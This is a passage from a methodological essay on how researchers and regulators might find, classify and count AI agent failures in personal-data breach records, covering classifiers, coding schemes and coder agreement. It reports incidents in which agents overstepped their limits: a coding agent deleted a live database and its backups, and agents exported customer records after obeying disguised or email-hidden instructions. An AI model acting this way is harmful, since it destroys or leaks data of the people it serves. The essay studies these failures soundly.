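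4. Merge duplicates. Wang and colleagues removed 29, which left 950 candidates. Kumar and colleagues looked for shared identifiers, sources or quotations, matching vendors and dates, and similar titles, and a person reviewed every proposed link. A hospital's notification, its letter to patients and the regulator's decision should become one case. If the same faulty agent causes breaches at two clinics, the researcher should link the cases but keep both. The AI Incident Database calls such related events "variants", according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), which proposes a way to link new reports to earlier incidents automatically.

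5. Screen the candidates by hand. Wang and colleagues checked each one against its news sources and excluded 255: 135 did not involve an agent, 52 involved no actual failure, and in 68 the harm did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it. That left 695. For breach records, the screener would ask whether an agent's own action affected personal data, and would need a separate pile for records that don't say.

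6. Read a random sample of the rejected records to estimate how many cases the search missed.

A language model can do the fifth step, but a person should check its matches before counting them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a script that uses a language model this way and tests it on cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. The script found 12 full matches for 2025. Six were about individual people, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite accounts covering many cases. A person could quickly tell these apart, but a simple count would have treated all 12 alike.

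### What the model search missed

In Wang and colleagues' sample, 23 of 280 rejected records belonged in the collection, which implies about 228 missed cases among all 2,775. That gives an estimate of the search's recall, the share of relevant records that it found:

recall = 695 ÷ (695 + 228) ≈ 75%

The 75% recall estimate rests on only 23 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 82%. It covers only incidents that were already in the two databases. All 23 cases fitted types of failure the team had already identified, so the search seems to have missed more examples of known problems rather than new kinds, although a rare type could easily be absent from a sample of 280.

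Few searches come with a check like this, and it makes the collection much more useful. But it worked partly because agent incidents were common in the material, making up roughly a quarter of the 3,754 records by the same estimate. They are probably far rarer in a privacy regulator's files.

### When almost every record is irrelevant

Nobody has published how many of the 39,407 Dutch notifications for 2025 involved an agent. Suppose 40 did, or about one in a thousand, and a regulator uses a classifier to sort the records into "agent" and "no agent". The classifier has a recall of 90%, meaning that it finds 90% of the records that involve an agent, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly rejects 99% of the rest.

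real cases flagged = 40 × 0.90 = 36

other records flagged = 39,367 × 0.01 ≈ 394

The classifier flags about 430 records, but only 36 of them, or 8%, are real agent cases. The rest are false positives, because there are so many irrelevant records that even a low error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones.

In the next table, recall stays at 90% and specificity varies. Reading time is calculated at five minutes per record, the top of the range the ICO gave for looking up details in its case files.

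| Specificity | Records flagged | Real cases among them | Share real | Time to read all flagged records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2,004 | 36 | 2% | 167 hours |
| 99% | 430 | 36 | 8% | 36 hours |
| 99.9% | 75 | 36 | 48% | 6 hours |
| 99.99% | 40 | 36 | 90% | 3 hours |

A mediocre classifier is worth having if people check what it flags. At five minutes a record, one person could read the 430 flagged records in about a week, or two people could each read all of them and compare their answers. Reading all 39,407 records would take nearly 3,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Some of the flagged records would take longer, since the regulator might have to phone the organisation and ask what the software did.

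On its own, the same classifier would be nearly useless for producing statistics. If the number of real cases doubled from 40 to 80, the number of flags would rise by only 8%, from 430 to 465. If a software update lowered the specificity from 99% to 98%, the number of flags would almost double, to 823, even if agents behaved the same as before.

*HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for fabricated references, shows the same effect with measured error rates. If 2% of references were fabricated, only 4% of the warnings from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 would be correct. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash caught fewer fabrications but raised far fewer false alarms, so 9.3% of its warnings would be correct. Newer models may well catch more fabrications and raise fewer false alarms, but agent cases could also make up much less than 2% of breach records.

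A statistician might try to correct the total instead of checking each record. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends a standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, for counts that come from an imperfect classifier:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of irrelevant records that the classifier flags, here 1%. With that figure, the formula correctly estimates 40 cases from 430 flags. But if the regulator had measured the rate as 0.9%, the formula would give 84. To measure it to within a tenth of a percentage point, staff would have to check about 19,000 notifications by hand, or half the file, which is much more work than reading the 430 flagged ones.

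Checking for missed cases is harder. In this example, the classifier misses four cases among the 38,977 records it rejects. A sample of 280 rejected records would almost certainly contain none of them, and that result would still be compatible with around 400 missed cases. The check that worked well for Wang and colleagues would therefore be almost uninformative here. Even if the classifier had missed ten cases, staff would have to read about 10,000 rejected records for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

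A better plan is to sample unevenly. Staff could read many of the rejected notifications that mention software and fewer of those about posted letters, then weight the results, though very uneven weights would make the estimate less precise. They could also take agent cases already known from the press or from complaints and see how many the classifier finds. This test would probably overstate the classifier's performance, since well-known cases tend to describe the agent more clearly than a hurried notification does.

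### How accurate automated extraction is

After finding a case, a researcher has to extract the facts, such as which product was involved, what it did and whose data it affected. There seems to be no published test of how accurately language models do this with breach notices or privacy regulators' decisions. *Canary in the Mine* (Mackenzie, Kesavan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study, and it used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 387 disciplinary decisions about engineers in Quebec. The model summarised each decision and listed the proven charges, and a simple pattern search then picked out the articles of the professional code.

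The team compared the method's results with their own reading of 77 decisions. The method found every violated article, and about 92% of the articles it extracted were correct. Some errors came from suspended proceedings, and others from charges repeated in the discussion of the sentence. Breach decisions could cause similar errors, because they often set out what an organisation or complainant alleged before recording what the regulator accepted.

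An article number is printed in the decision, though, so it is relatively easy to extract. A researcher studying agents usually has to judge what happened from an incomplete description, and such judgements can be much less accurate. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of security risk or mark them as out of scope. A reviewer labelled 1,200 incidents before seeing the models' answers. Precision ranged from 93% for the best categories to 13% for the worst, a narrow class of weaknesses in how AI systems store and look up information.

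The models did badly where categories overlapped. For the exposure of an AI system's hidden instructions, precision was 31%, partly because attackers often expose the instructions to write better malicious ones. Breach records would have similar overlaps, for example when an employee puts patient data into a chatbot that then emails it to someone. Lambros and Wilson also tried four frontier models, and none beat their existing baseline, which suggests that unclear categories were part of the problem.

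A recent model did better in *Whose Risks Count?*, where Claude Opus 5.5 coded 9,001 AI incidents and had to support every label with a quotation. Its agreement with a human coder on 100 incidents was 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is strong evidence that current models can code clearly described incidents. But a sample of 100 is too small to distinguish a specificity of 99% from one of 99.9%, and in the Dutch example the lower specificity would produce about 350 more false flags.

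Human labels are also an imperfect standard. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people independently labelled 300 records of how organisations and authorities responded to AI incidents, and each agreed more closely with the model's labels than with the other person's. When a model and a reviewer disagree about a vague breach notice, the disagreement may come from the notice's vagueness rather than from an error by either one.

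Omissions are harder to notice than wrong answers. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) describes an audit of 220 company filings for which four models had all recorded no threshold in the company's loan terms. Readings of the full filings found a threshold in 16 of the 220, and every error came from a rule applied by the software the models shared. If four models agreed that a breach record doesn't mention an agent, their agreement would therefore be weaker evidence than it looks, especially if all four had received the same shortened text.

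The software may fail to process some documents. In *What Are the Facts?* (2025), a language model extracted the facts established in criminal-court opinions, with high quality in about 92% of the test cases. On 200 difficult cases this fell to 84%, and in 12% the model found no factual statement. Five opinions in the main test failed because they were too long or set off the provider's content filters, probably over subjects such as narcotics. Breach decisions about addiction clinics or sexual health could set off the same filters, so the most sensitive cases might go missing.

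Several of these problems have practical remedies. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), which collects reports of cloud failures, first compared language models with human coders on a small sample. It then used a vote among three models for fields where accuracy exceeded 70% and left the other fields to people. A regulator should probably require higher accuracy for the cause of a breach. Repeating the extraction also helps, because language models can give different results for the same document, as *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) found with security reports.

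Simple rules may be enough to extract dates, sectors and article numbers. *RTI-Bench* (2026) used them on decisions of India's information commission, which follow standard templates, and reached a precision of 95.3% in under two minutes at no cost. It avoided language models partly because the models' errors in legal labels would be hard to detect. Rules would work less well for the cause of a breach, which every organisation describes in its own words.

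Automated extraction makes the most sense for very large collections. Rehaag (2026), in *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar*, used AI tools with human review to study nearly 29,000 Canadian refugee decisions, far more than one researcher could read closely. But if a search ended with 36 confirmed agent failures, one person could code them all in about two weeks at two hours a case, so the regulator would gain more from using language models to find the cases than to code them.

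## Classifying agent failures in breach records

A researcher who has confirmed that a breach record describes an agent failure then has to decide which facts to code. Regulators partly make that decision in advance, because their notification forms determine what organisations write down. In June 2026 the EU's privacy regulators published a draft of a common form, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for personal data breach notification* (2026). Comments closed on 5 August, and the EDPB will decide when regulators should start using the form, according to its consultation page. Regulators don't have to adopt it, though DLA Piper thinks most of them probably will.

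### Where an agent failure would go on the European form

The draft EDPB template gives organisations 25 options for the nature of the incident, including "other" and "to be determined". For the cause, they indicate whether it was internal or external and whether it was malicious or non-malicious, or answer that they don't know. None of these options mentions AI. In *Contribution to the Public Consultation on the EDPB Template*, Tfeyl (2026) criticised both lists for overlooking breaches that involve AI systems.

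An organisation would have to record an agent's failure under a category written for staff errors, attacks or faulty software, and often several would fit.

| What the agent did | Options that could fit | Cause on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Attached one customer's invoice to a reply to another | Data sent by mistake; misdelivery; data displayed to the wrong recipient | Internal, non-malicious |
| Merged two patients' files | Mix-up of records; unauthorised modification; technical malfunction | Internal, non-malicious |
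| Deleted a customer database | Data deleted or destroyed; incorrect access permissions; technical malfunction | Internal or external, non-malicious |
| Obeyed instructions hidden in an email and sent files to an attacker | Data exfiltration; social engineering; exploited vulnerability | External, malicious |
| Recorded a hospital meeting through an old invitation | Unauthorised access; incorrect access permissions; data sent by mistake | Internal or external, non-malicious |

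Two organisations with the same failure could choose different options, and the draft does not specify whether they may choose more than one. The cause can also be ambiguous. In the Ontario case, a hospital could answer "internal" because it had not removed the invitation, or "external" because the tool belonged to a doctor who had left. Either answer would group the breach with ordinary human errors. *Public Consultation Feedback* (2026), one practitioner's response to the consultation, proposed an option for data exposed through a live meeting, recording or transcript. This would fit the Ontario case better but still would not show that an agent was involved.

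The free-text fields are more promising. The organisation must describe the incident, if possible with its root cause, and list the systems, software and services involved. It must also explain how it discovered the breach, what it did to limit the damage and what it will change. An answer such as "we have removed the assistant's permission to send email" would show that an agent was involved even if the description of the cause did not. The organisation must also identify any processor involved, and vendor names may help too.

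But an organisation could fill in all of these fields without mentioning an agent. The draft's examples of software are "Accounting software" and "Payment system software", and a clinic that followed them might write "appointment software" for a scheduling agent. Craddock (2026), in *Comments on the EDPB Template [2026] for personal data breach notification*, points out that answers about root cause and systems are often missing or partial in first filings. A researcher should therefore code the latest version of a filing and keep the earlier ones for comparison.

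The form also has a gap on reversibility. When data has been altered, organisations say whether they can reverse the damage, but only if there is evidence of illegal or wrong use. Suppose an agent merged two patients' files and a clerk noticed before anyone had relied on the result. The clinic would choose the option for alteration without such evidence, and that answer would not show whether it could separate the files again. For a lost database, however, the organisation has to say whether the loss of access is temporary or permanent.

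### What existing schemes record

Researchers have built several schemes for classifying AI incidents and security breaches, and the same event would look quite different in each. Wang and colleagues summarise a case in which a coding agent made by Cursor deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, and its backups, in about nine seconds. The agent was doing a routine task, using an access token issued for managing web domains that also allowed it to delete live data.

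The Agent Incident Registry, by Kumar and colleagues, comes closest to the classification that breach records need. Besides causal role, it covers how an event became public, how autonomously the system acted, which of twelve kinds of system was involved, what triggered the event and whether it harmed a real party. It rates autonomy by what the agent did in the event, not by what its vendor advertises. Replit's agent counts as semi-autonomous because it issued several destructive commands without approval for each one while carrying out a task the user had given it.

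The Registry's public sources often lack the facts that would explain a failure. The tools an agent could use are unknown in all 487 records, and too few sources describe the agent's authority or whether anyone could reverse the damage. A regulator can ask an organisation for these facts, so breach records might cover them better than the Registry does.

Wang and colleagues classify breakdowns between an agent and the people who use or encounter it. Their 12 failure modes include "boundary violation", where the agent does more than the user asked, and "no timely intervention", where people see the problem but have no real chance to stop it. One incident can involve several modes. The Ontario recording would fit "overextension of delegated authority", which covers permissions that outlast their original purpose. Many of the other modes depend on what a person could see, stop or undo, but a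 breach notification is more likely to describe data, systems and dates, so a coder would often have to guess whether they apply.

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) coded 62 agent failures by the earliest layer of control that could have stopped them. The layers are the individual agent, the interaction between agents, human supervision, and operations such as monitoring and rollback. They assigned 52 of the failures to the individual agent layer. They acknowledge that the rule favours this layer, because better limits on the agent would also have stopped many failures that supervisors missed. The rule would be harder to apply to breach records, because a coder would have to judge what could have prevented an event when the record may not establish what happened.

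Lee and colleagues' taxonomy of AI privacy risks draws on 321 documented incidents, which the researchers compared with a baseline from before AI. Wang and colleagues point out that its categories describe privacy risks rather than interactions between people and agents. The taxonomy may therefore help a researcher describe the harm to the people affected, but not explain what the agent did.

VERIS, a vocabulary that security teams use to record incidents, covers who acted, what they did, which asset it affected and whether data lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. This suits breach records well, except that VERIS sorts actors into outsiders, insiders and business partners, with no category for AI agents. Someone classifying an agent's mistake would probably record it as an insider's error, so the statistics would not show that an agent was involved.

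| Scheme | What one entry represents | Probable coding of the PocketOS deletion | What it cannot record well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry | An event, campaign or vulnerability that became public | Agent acted; coding agent; no adversary; real harm | Who granted the access; how late the organisation reported |
| Wang and colleagues | An incident with one or more breakdowns between an agent and people | No timely intervention | Failures entirely between agents; the source of the agent's permissions |
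| CASE | A failure with a detailed account of its mechanism | Individual agent, with operations as a further layer | Cases with thin descriptions; the people affected |
| Lee and colleagues | An AI privacy incident | A type of privacy risk, if the database held personal data | The agent's actions and access |
| VERIS | A security incident | An insider's error; loss of availability | An agent as distinct from the person or company using it |

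### A coding scheme for breach records

No existing scheme would work unchanged, but a researcher could combine parts of existing schemes. In the scheme below, each entry records one event at one organisation, and entries for events caused by the same vendor's fault share a reference number.

| Field | Values | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role | Agent acted; AI was the target; person acted on its output; person put data into it | Is this an agent failure? |
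| Trigger | Ordinary task; standing setting or schedule; attacker's instructions; other attack | Would defences against attackers have helped? |
| Access held | Read; record; send; change; delete; also whether it exceeded what the task needed | Could narrower permissions have limited the damage? |
| Who granted it | Organisation; individual user; vendor's default; left over from an earlier role or task | Whose decision would have to change? |
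| Action taken | Read; recorded; disclosed; altered; deleted; cut off access | What did the agent do to the data? |
| Reversibility | Fully undone; partly undone; impossible to undo | Would backups or an undo function help? |
| How discovered | Agent's own message; staff; monitoring; vendor; affected person; other outsider | Which failures are likely to stay hidden? |
| Delay | Days from event to discovery, and from discovery to report | How long did the problem last, and how much time did the organisation have to investigate? |
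| People affected | Number, exact or estimated, and their relation to the organisation | How many people did the failure reach, and were they vulnerable? |
| Vendor chain | Agent's vendor; model developer; other services involved | Could the same fault have occurred elsewhere? |
| Strength of evidence | Logs or forensic report; organisation's own account; secondhand account | How far can a conclusion rely on the record? |

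Some fields can take several values. An agent may read a file, change it and send it to someone, and all three actions matter.

Separate fields for the access held and who granted it are less simple than a single permissions field, but they distinguish problems with different remedies. At PocketOS, a token allowed more than its purpose required, and a narrower token might have prevented the deletion. In Ontario, an invitation stayed active after it was no longer needed, and an expiry date might have prevented the recording.

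Each field also needs the value "not stated", which is different from "none". Kumar and colleagues code a safeguard as unknown, rather than missing, when a source does not mention it. Telukunta and colleagues, who scored 35 companies' use of agents from public documents, instead counted a control as absent if they found no evidence of it, and all 35 companies fell into the lowest band. They describe the scores as lower bounds, which is reasonable, but the same approach to a short breach notice would treat whatever the organisation left out as a finding about its agent.

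Results should show how many records have no answer. Suppose 30 of 100 records show who granted the agent's access, and in 20 of those 30 it was an individual user. The share of all 100 cases in which a user granted access could be anywhere from 20% to 90%, depending on the other 70, so it would be misleading to report it as two thirds.

The coder should also distinguish "not stated" from "investigated but unknown". A phone call might get an answer that a hospital left out of its report, but it will not help if the hospital has already looked for logs and found that none exist.

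Each field should have its own grade for strength of evidence. In the Ontario case, there is good evidence that the tool recorded the meeting but almost none about its settings. A single grade for the whole record would either overstate the evidence about the settings or understate the evidence that the tool recorded the meeting.

The scheme leaves out autonomy, though there is a fair case for adding it. Wang and colleagues coded only two levels of autonomy, based on whether a person was involved at each step, and their coders agreed very closely. But their sources seldom had enough detail for finer levels, and a breach notice may not even include whether anyone approved the agent's action. The field would be worth adding if a trial on real notifications showed that coders could usually fill it in.

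### Three cases, coded

The next table applies the scheme to the Ontario recording, the PocketOS deletion and an incident at an unnamed financial services firm, where someone got an agent to export 45,000 customer records by phrasing the request as routine administration. The PocketOS and financial firm cases are public incidents rather than breach records. The coding relies only on Wang and colleagues' short summaries, so "Not stated" means the summary does not give the fact.

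| Field | Ontario hospital | PocketOS | Financial firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal role | Agent acted | Agent acted | Agent acted |
| Trigger | Standing setting, probably | Ordinary task | Attacker's instructions |
| Access held | Read a calendar, record meetings, send email | Delete live data; more than the task needed | Export customer records |
| Who granted it | Individual user; left over from an earlier role | Not stated | Not stated |
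| Action taken | Recorded; disclosed | Deleted | Disclosed |
| Reversibility | Partly undone | Not stated | Not stated |
| How discovered | Agent's own message | Not stated | Not stated |
| Delay | 85 days from event to report | Not stated | Not stated |
| People affected | Seven patients | Not stated | Not stated; 45,000 records |
| Vendor chain | Otter.ai | Cursor; Claude Opus 4.6; Railway, a hosting service | Not stated |
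| Strength of evidence | Organisation's own account | Secondhand account | Secondhand account |

Two careful coders would probably disagree about several of these entries. For the trigger in the Ontario entry, one might choose "standing setting" because the tool joined a meeting that its user did not attend, while the other might choose "not stated" because nobody established how the physician had configured it. They could also disagree about who granted the access, since the physician installed the tool but the hospital's invitation let it into the meeting.

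Even the number of people affected is uncertain. Seven patients' details leaked, but the tool also recorded the doctors' voices, which are personal data too, so a coder who counted everyone in the recording would get a higher number. The European form lists the number of people separately from the number of records. This distinction matters for the financial firm, whose 45,000 records could describe 45,000 customers or far fewer.

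Coders could also disagree about the AI's causal role in the financial firm's case. One might code it as the target because someone tricked it, while another might code it as the actor because it exported the data. Coders can settle this with a simple rule that assigns the causal role by whose action affected the data and records the attacker under the trigger. The rule would not show whether the attacker was an outsider or an employee, because the summary doesn't say who made the request.

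"Not stated" is the safer code for whether the PocketOS loss could be undone. The agent also deleted the backups, but the hosting service or someone else could have kept a copy. It is also unclear from the summary whether the database held personal data, and therefore whether the event would belong in a privacy regulator's records.

"Partly undone" is a compromise for the Ontario case. The hospital got some recipients to delete the email, but it cannot make people forget what they read. A codebook would have to specify whether deleting copies counts as undoing a disclosure, or coders would each apply their own definition of "undone".

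### How well coders agree

Written rules reduce such disagreements, and researchers usually measure the rest by having two people code the same cases independently. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but this can be misleading if most cases have the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

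Telukunta and colleagues had AI models from two companies screen and code 363 possible incidents. The models disagreed on 32, so they agreed on 91%. The paper's kappa of 0.64 implies that they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, largely because most candidates did not qualify:

(0.91 − 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 0.64

The correction for chance agreement matters even more for rare events. If two people each mark 10 of 1,000 breach records as agent cases, but only five records are on both lists, they agree on 99% of the 1,000 records. Kappa is only about 0.5, which better reflects that only half of each list matches the other.

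An earlier check in the same study gave a kappa of 0.83, but it compared one model's answers to two differently worded prompts. A model can repeat the same misreading under both prompts, so the lower figure is a better guide to how closely independent coders would agree.

Most disagreements between the two companies' models were about whether an incident involved an agent. After the lead author settled them, the collection grew from 50 incidents to 62. A dispute about definitions can therefore change the count by about a quarter before anyone classifies the failures.

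The models agreed much less on which further layers of control had contributed to a failure. On average, both models identified only about 17% of the further layers that either one identified for an incident. This weakens the paper's main finding about the failures, that 82% involved more than one layer, because that figure depends on these codes. The lead author reviewed the disagreements, but one person's decisions do not show that another coder would reach the same result.

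Wang and colleagues did considerably better with human coders. Two of them independently coded 139 incidents, with kappas from 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes and 0.95 for autonomy. They had written the codebook together and revised it more than sixteen times, so people who knew only the written definitions might agree less often. For breach records, it would be worth testing the scheme on coders who had no part in designing it, and publishing a kappa for each field, because easy agreement on dates could raise the average and obscure poor agreement on who granted access.

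Kumar and colleagues report no agreement statistic. Their second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, and people tend to accept an answer they have already seen. Instead of measuring agreement, the team marked records with a debatable causal role and tested how much those records could change a result.

Of the 380 records coded as agent action, 124 (33%) involved real harm. To find the lowest possible share, the team counted disputed records with harm as something other than agent action, and disputed records without harm as agent action. For the highest share, they did the reverse. The share ranged from 27% to 42%. This range accounts only for disagreement about causal role, not for the many failures that never became public.

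Counting the disputed records both ways shows how much the result could depend on them. Leaving them out would have given 32%, almost the same as the original figure, and a reader might have concluded that the disputes hardly mattered. Breach researchers could count disputed records both ways for any field on which coders disagree, using the data they already have. With only 20 or 30 agent cases, a few disputed ones could change which cause appears most common.

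## What regulators' files contain on AI so far

Regulators have described few breaches involving AI in any detail, and in most of them an employee put personal data into a chatbot. In September 2026, Spain's regulator announced its first notification about an AI agent, but an attacker was using that agent. Of the twelve cases discussed below, only the Ontario recording is clearly an agent failure.

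### Employees who put personal data into chatbots

In August 2024 the Dutch regulator said it had recently received several reports of employees sharing personal data with AI chatbots. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Caution* (2024) describes two of them. An employee of a general practice had entered patients' medical data, against the practice's rules, and an employee of a telecom company had entered a file that included customers' addresses. Most companies behind chatbots store what users enter, so they may end up holding data they have no right to.

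The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers this a breach if the employee goes against what the employer has agreed with staff. If the organisation's policy allows chatbots, it is not a breach, though it is often still illegal. The law firm Alston & Bird reads the guidance a little more cautiously, saying a violation of company policy "could be sufficient" to make it a breach.

Suppose receptionists at two clinics each paste a list of patients into the same chatbot. One clinic forbids this and the other allows it. Only the clinic with the ban has a breach to report, although the patients of both are equally exposed. A count of chatbot breaches therefore partly measures how many employers ban chatbots. It could fall because employers dropped their bans, even if employees pasted as much as before.

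The same reasoning would probably apply to agents. If an employee connects an unapproved agent to a work mailbox, the connection itself may be a breach, because the agent's provider gains access to the mail. The notification would mention an agent even though the agent had done nothing wrong. Researchers would need to separate these cases from ones where the agent sent or deleted something.

In 2025 the Dutch regulator counted dozens of reports about chatbots among the year's 39,407. Even 99 would be only about one in 400. But one report can cover a lot of data. Municipal staff in Eindhoven uploaded 2,368 files to public AI websites in 30 days. Some of those files may have contained no personal data, but they came from just one employer. An organisation will usually discover such uploads only if it checks its staff's web traffic, so the national figure is probably low more because few organisations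 check than because employees rarely do this.

A breach in the Australian state of New South Wales shows how long an upload can stay out of public view. In March 2025 a temporary worker at the NSW Reconstruction Authority uploaded to ChatGPT a spreadsheet about flood victims who had applied to a programme that buys back or improves homes in flood-prone areas. According to Public Spectrum's *Reinforcing data privacy in the AI era*, the spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows about 2,031 people and included health information. Counting rows as people would overstate the number affected about sixfold.

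The Authority made the breach public more than six months later, on a public holiday. Public Spectrum gives the date as 14 October, which must be wrong because Dissent (2025) had already covered the announcement on 6 October in *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims’ data to ChatGPT*. An eight-day error is small compared with a delay of about 205 days, but it would matter to a researcher checking whether an organisation had met a 72-hour deadline.

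### When someone relied on the chatbot's answer

In two other Australian cases, somebody also acted on what the chatbot wrote. A child protection worker in Victoria used the free version of ChatGPT to draft a court report. The report mentioned a doll that should have been a sign of risk to the child. According to *Workplace use of GenAI breaches privacy laws*, an article by the New Zealand law firm Simpson Grierson, the report later cited the same doll as an example of the parents providing "age appropriate toys". This made the danger to the child look smaller than it was.

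One of the department's representatives raised concerns about the report. The department investigated, withdrew the report from the court and notified the state's information commissioner in December 2023. The commissioner was the first in Australia to make findings about an employee's use of generative AI, according to *GenAI in the workplace*, an article by the Australian law firm Corrs.

The other case comes from the OAIC, Australia's federal privacy regulator. Against company policy, an insurance employee put a customer's application for financial hardship support into ChatGPT to summarize it. The application included details about the customer's health and family. *Australian Regulator Warns Businesses of Privacy Risks From Workplace Generative AI Tools* (Werner, 2025) reports that the summary left out key information and that the insurer then rejected the application, which caused the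 customer significant harm.

This second account is weaker evidence than it looks because OAIC's *GenAI tools in the workplace* describes it as "a fictional example based on a notification". A researcher can conclude that the regulator received a notification about an employee using ChatGPT, but not that any particular detail is true. The rejected application, for example, may have happened, or the regulator may have added it to make the lesson clearer.

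In both cases the faulty text was arguably more dangerous than the disclosure to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. But such an event would normally be reportable because of the disclosure. If the insurer's staff had used an approved tool that left out the same information, the customer would have lost the same application and the OAIC would probably have received no notification. As employers replace public chatbots with approved ones, errors like these may disappear from the records without becoming less common.

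An approved agent that both summarised and rejected applications could do the same harm without any employee making a mistake. That would be a clearer AI failure than the insurance case, but less likely to be reported to the OAIC as a breach.

### The ChatGPT bug and the Italian fine

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. OpenAI traced it to an open-source software library that the service used to store and fetch data. The language model's behaviour played no part, and a similar fault in an online shop could have shown customers each other's orders.

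The bug does not fit any of the four causal roles. The AI did not act, nobody attacked it, and nobody acted on its output. Users had put their data into the service, but that was not what went wrong. A coding scheme for breach records therefore needs a fifth role, in which the AI service is only where the fault occurred. Without it, some coders would probably count such a bug as an attack and others as something the AI did.

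Two regulators objected to how OpenAI handled reporting the leak. South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company 3.6 million won, roughly $3,000, in July 2023 for failing to report it in time. Italy's regulator, the Garante, first issued an emergency ban on ChatGPT, then in November 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. The Garante faulted OpenAI for not reporting the breach, but its decision also covered larger issues, including OpenAI's legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data.

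The Court of Rome suspended the Italian decision on 21 March 2025, and the decision later disappeared from the Garante's website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that the court ruled on a single point of jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

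The annulment therefore leaves open whether OpenAI should have reported the bug to the Garante, but it casts no doubt on whether the bug happened. A researcher should keep the case and mark the decision as annulled, because annulling a decision doesn't make the facts in it false. The case would be missing from any set of decisions collected from the Garante's website after the Garante removed this one. The court's full reasons were not available until 28 May, so a researcher who recorded the annulment in March 2026 would have had to wait for them.

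### Breaches at companies that sell AI products

Three breaches that became public in 2025 involved suppliers of AI products:

- Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat assistant for company websites. Attackers stole access tokens that connected Drift to other services, and used them to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies.
- Paradox.ai runs a chatbot that screens job applicants for McDonald's. Security researchers got into an administrator's account with the password "123456" and could see applicants' chats.
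- Serviceaide sells AI tools for IT support. It left a database open to the internet that held data on about 483,000 patients of Catholic Health, a hospital group in New York State.

In the public accounts, the causes were stolen tokens, a weak password and an exposed database. None of these required an AI system to do anything unexpected, and the same things happen at companies that sell ordinary software. The notices that affected companies sent might add details about how the products behaved, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that they do.

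Still, the access that companies had given to Drift made the theft worse. A chat assistant is more useful to a sales team if it can read customer records, but that access also makes its tokens more valuable to a thief. As companies connect agents to more of their systems, such breaches could become more damaging even if the agents work perfectly. As with the AddComm attack, hundreds of a vendor's customers may also each have to report the same theft.

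### The attacker's agent in Spain

On 14 September 2026 Francisco Pérez Bes of Spain's privacy regulator announced the country's first notification of a breach carried out with an AI agent. AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, his blog post, describes the attack in four steps:

1. The agent searched generic files for vulnerabilities.
2. It logged in successfully.
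3. Once inside, it looked for flaws in the application on its own.
4. It found one, which let it change personal data and open invoices.

The details came from the affected organisation's own notification, which the AEPD still had to analyse. Pérez Bes did not name the model the attacker used, and he pointed out that its use does not mean anyone had compromised the model or its provider. He also wrote that one notification cannot establish a trend, though he considered it a significant sign that such attacks are no longer theoretical.

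In the Spanish case, the agent apparently did what its operator wanted, so the case is not an agent failure. But the headline *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) could just as well describe a company's own agent going wrong. A coder who recorded only the causal role would enter "agent acted" for both Spain and Ontario, so the coding scheme should also record whom the agent was working for.

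"First" is also hard to interpret here, because other agents may have attacked Spanish organisations earlier without anyone recognising them. A victim usually has to infer from its logs that an agent was behind an attack, for example from the speed and variety of the requests, but an ordinary script or a skilled person with good tools can leave similar traces. The AEPD's form also has no category for AI, so the regulator would learn of an agent only if the organisation described one.

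The AEPD (2026) counted 4,494 breach notifications in the twelve months to June 2026. The monthly number rose from 287 in February to 786 in March and stayed above 500 through June. Attackers' use of AI agents might have contributed to this increase, but the statistics can't show whether it did.

Of the 477 filings that the AEPD broke down by type in its June statistics, 418 involved a loss of confidentiality and only 20 a loss of integrity, meaning that somebody or something had altered data. Those 20 seem a practical place to look for AI agents. The agent in Spain altered data, and a company's own agent would too if it merged the wrong files. An employee of the regulator could read all 20 filings in a day or two and ask the organisations what had made the changes. This would miss agents that only leaked data, but it would take far less time than reading every filing.

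The announcement may make future Spanish figures difficult to interpret. According to Constantin, Pérez Bes wants organisations' risk analyses to explicitly cover attacks that use AI, instead of referring generally to malware or phishing. Organisations that follow this advice will probably look harder for agents in their logs and mention them more often in breach notifications. If the AEPD receives twenty such notifications in 2027, attackers may be using more agents, or victims may have become better at recognising them.

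### Agents that failed at their own work

That leaves the Ontario recording, which has no counterpart among the Dutch, Spanish and Australian cases. One case is little evidence, even though companies now use agents for a lot of office work.

Good behaviour by agents is unlikely to explain why regulators have described so few agent failures. Kumar and colleagues' registry contains dozens of failures that had real consequences and involved no adversary. Many of them would not count as personal data breaches, but journalists and researchers have still found far more such failures than regulators have described.

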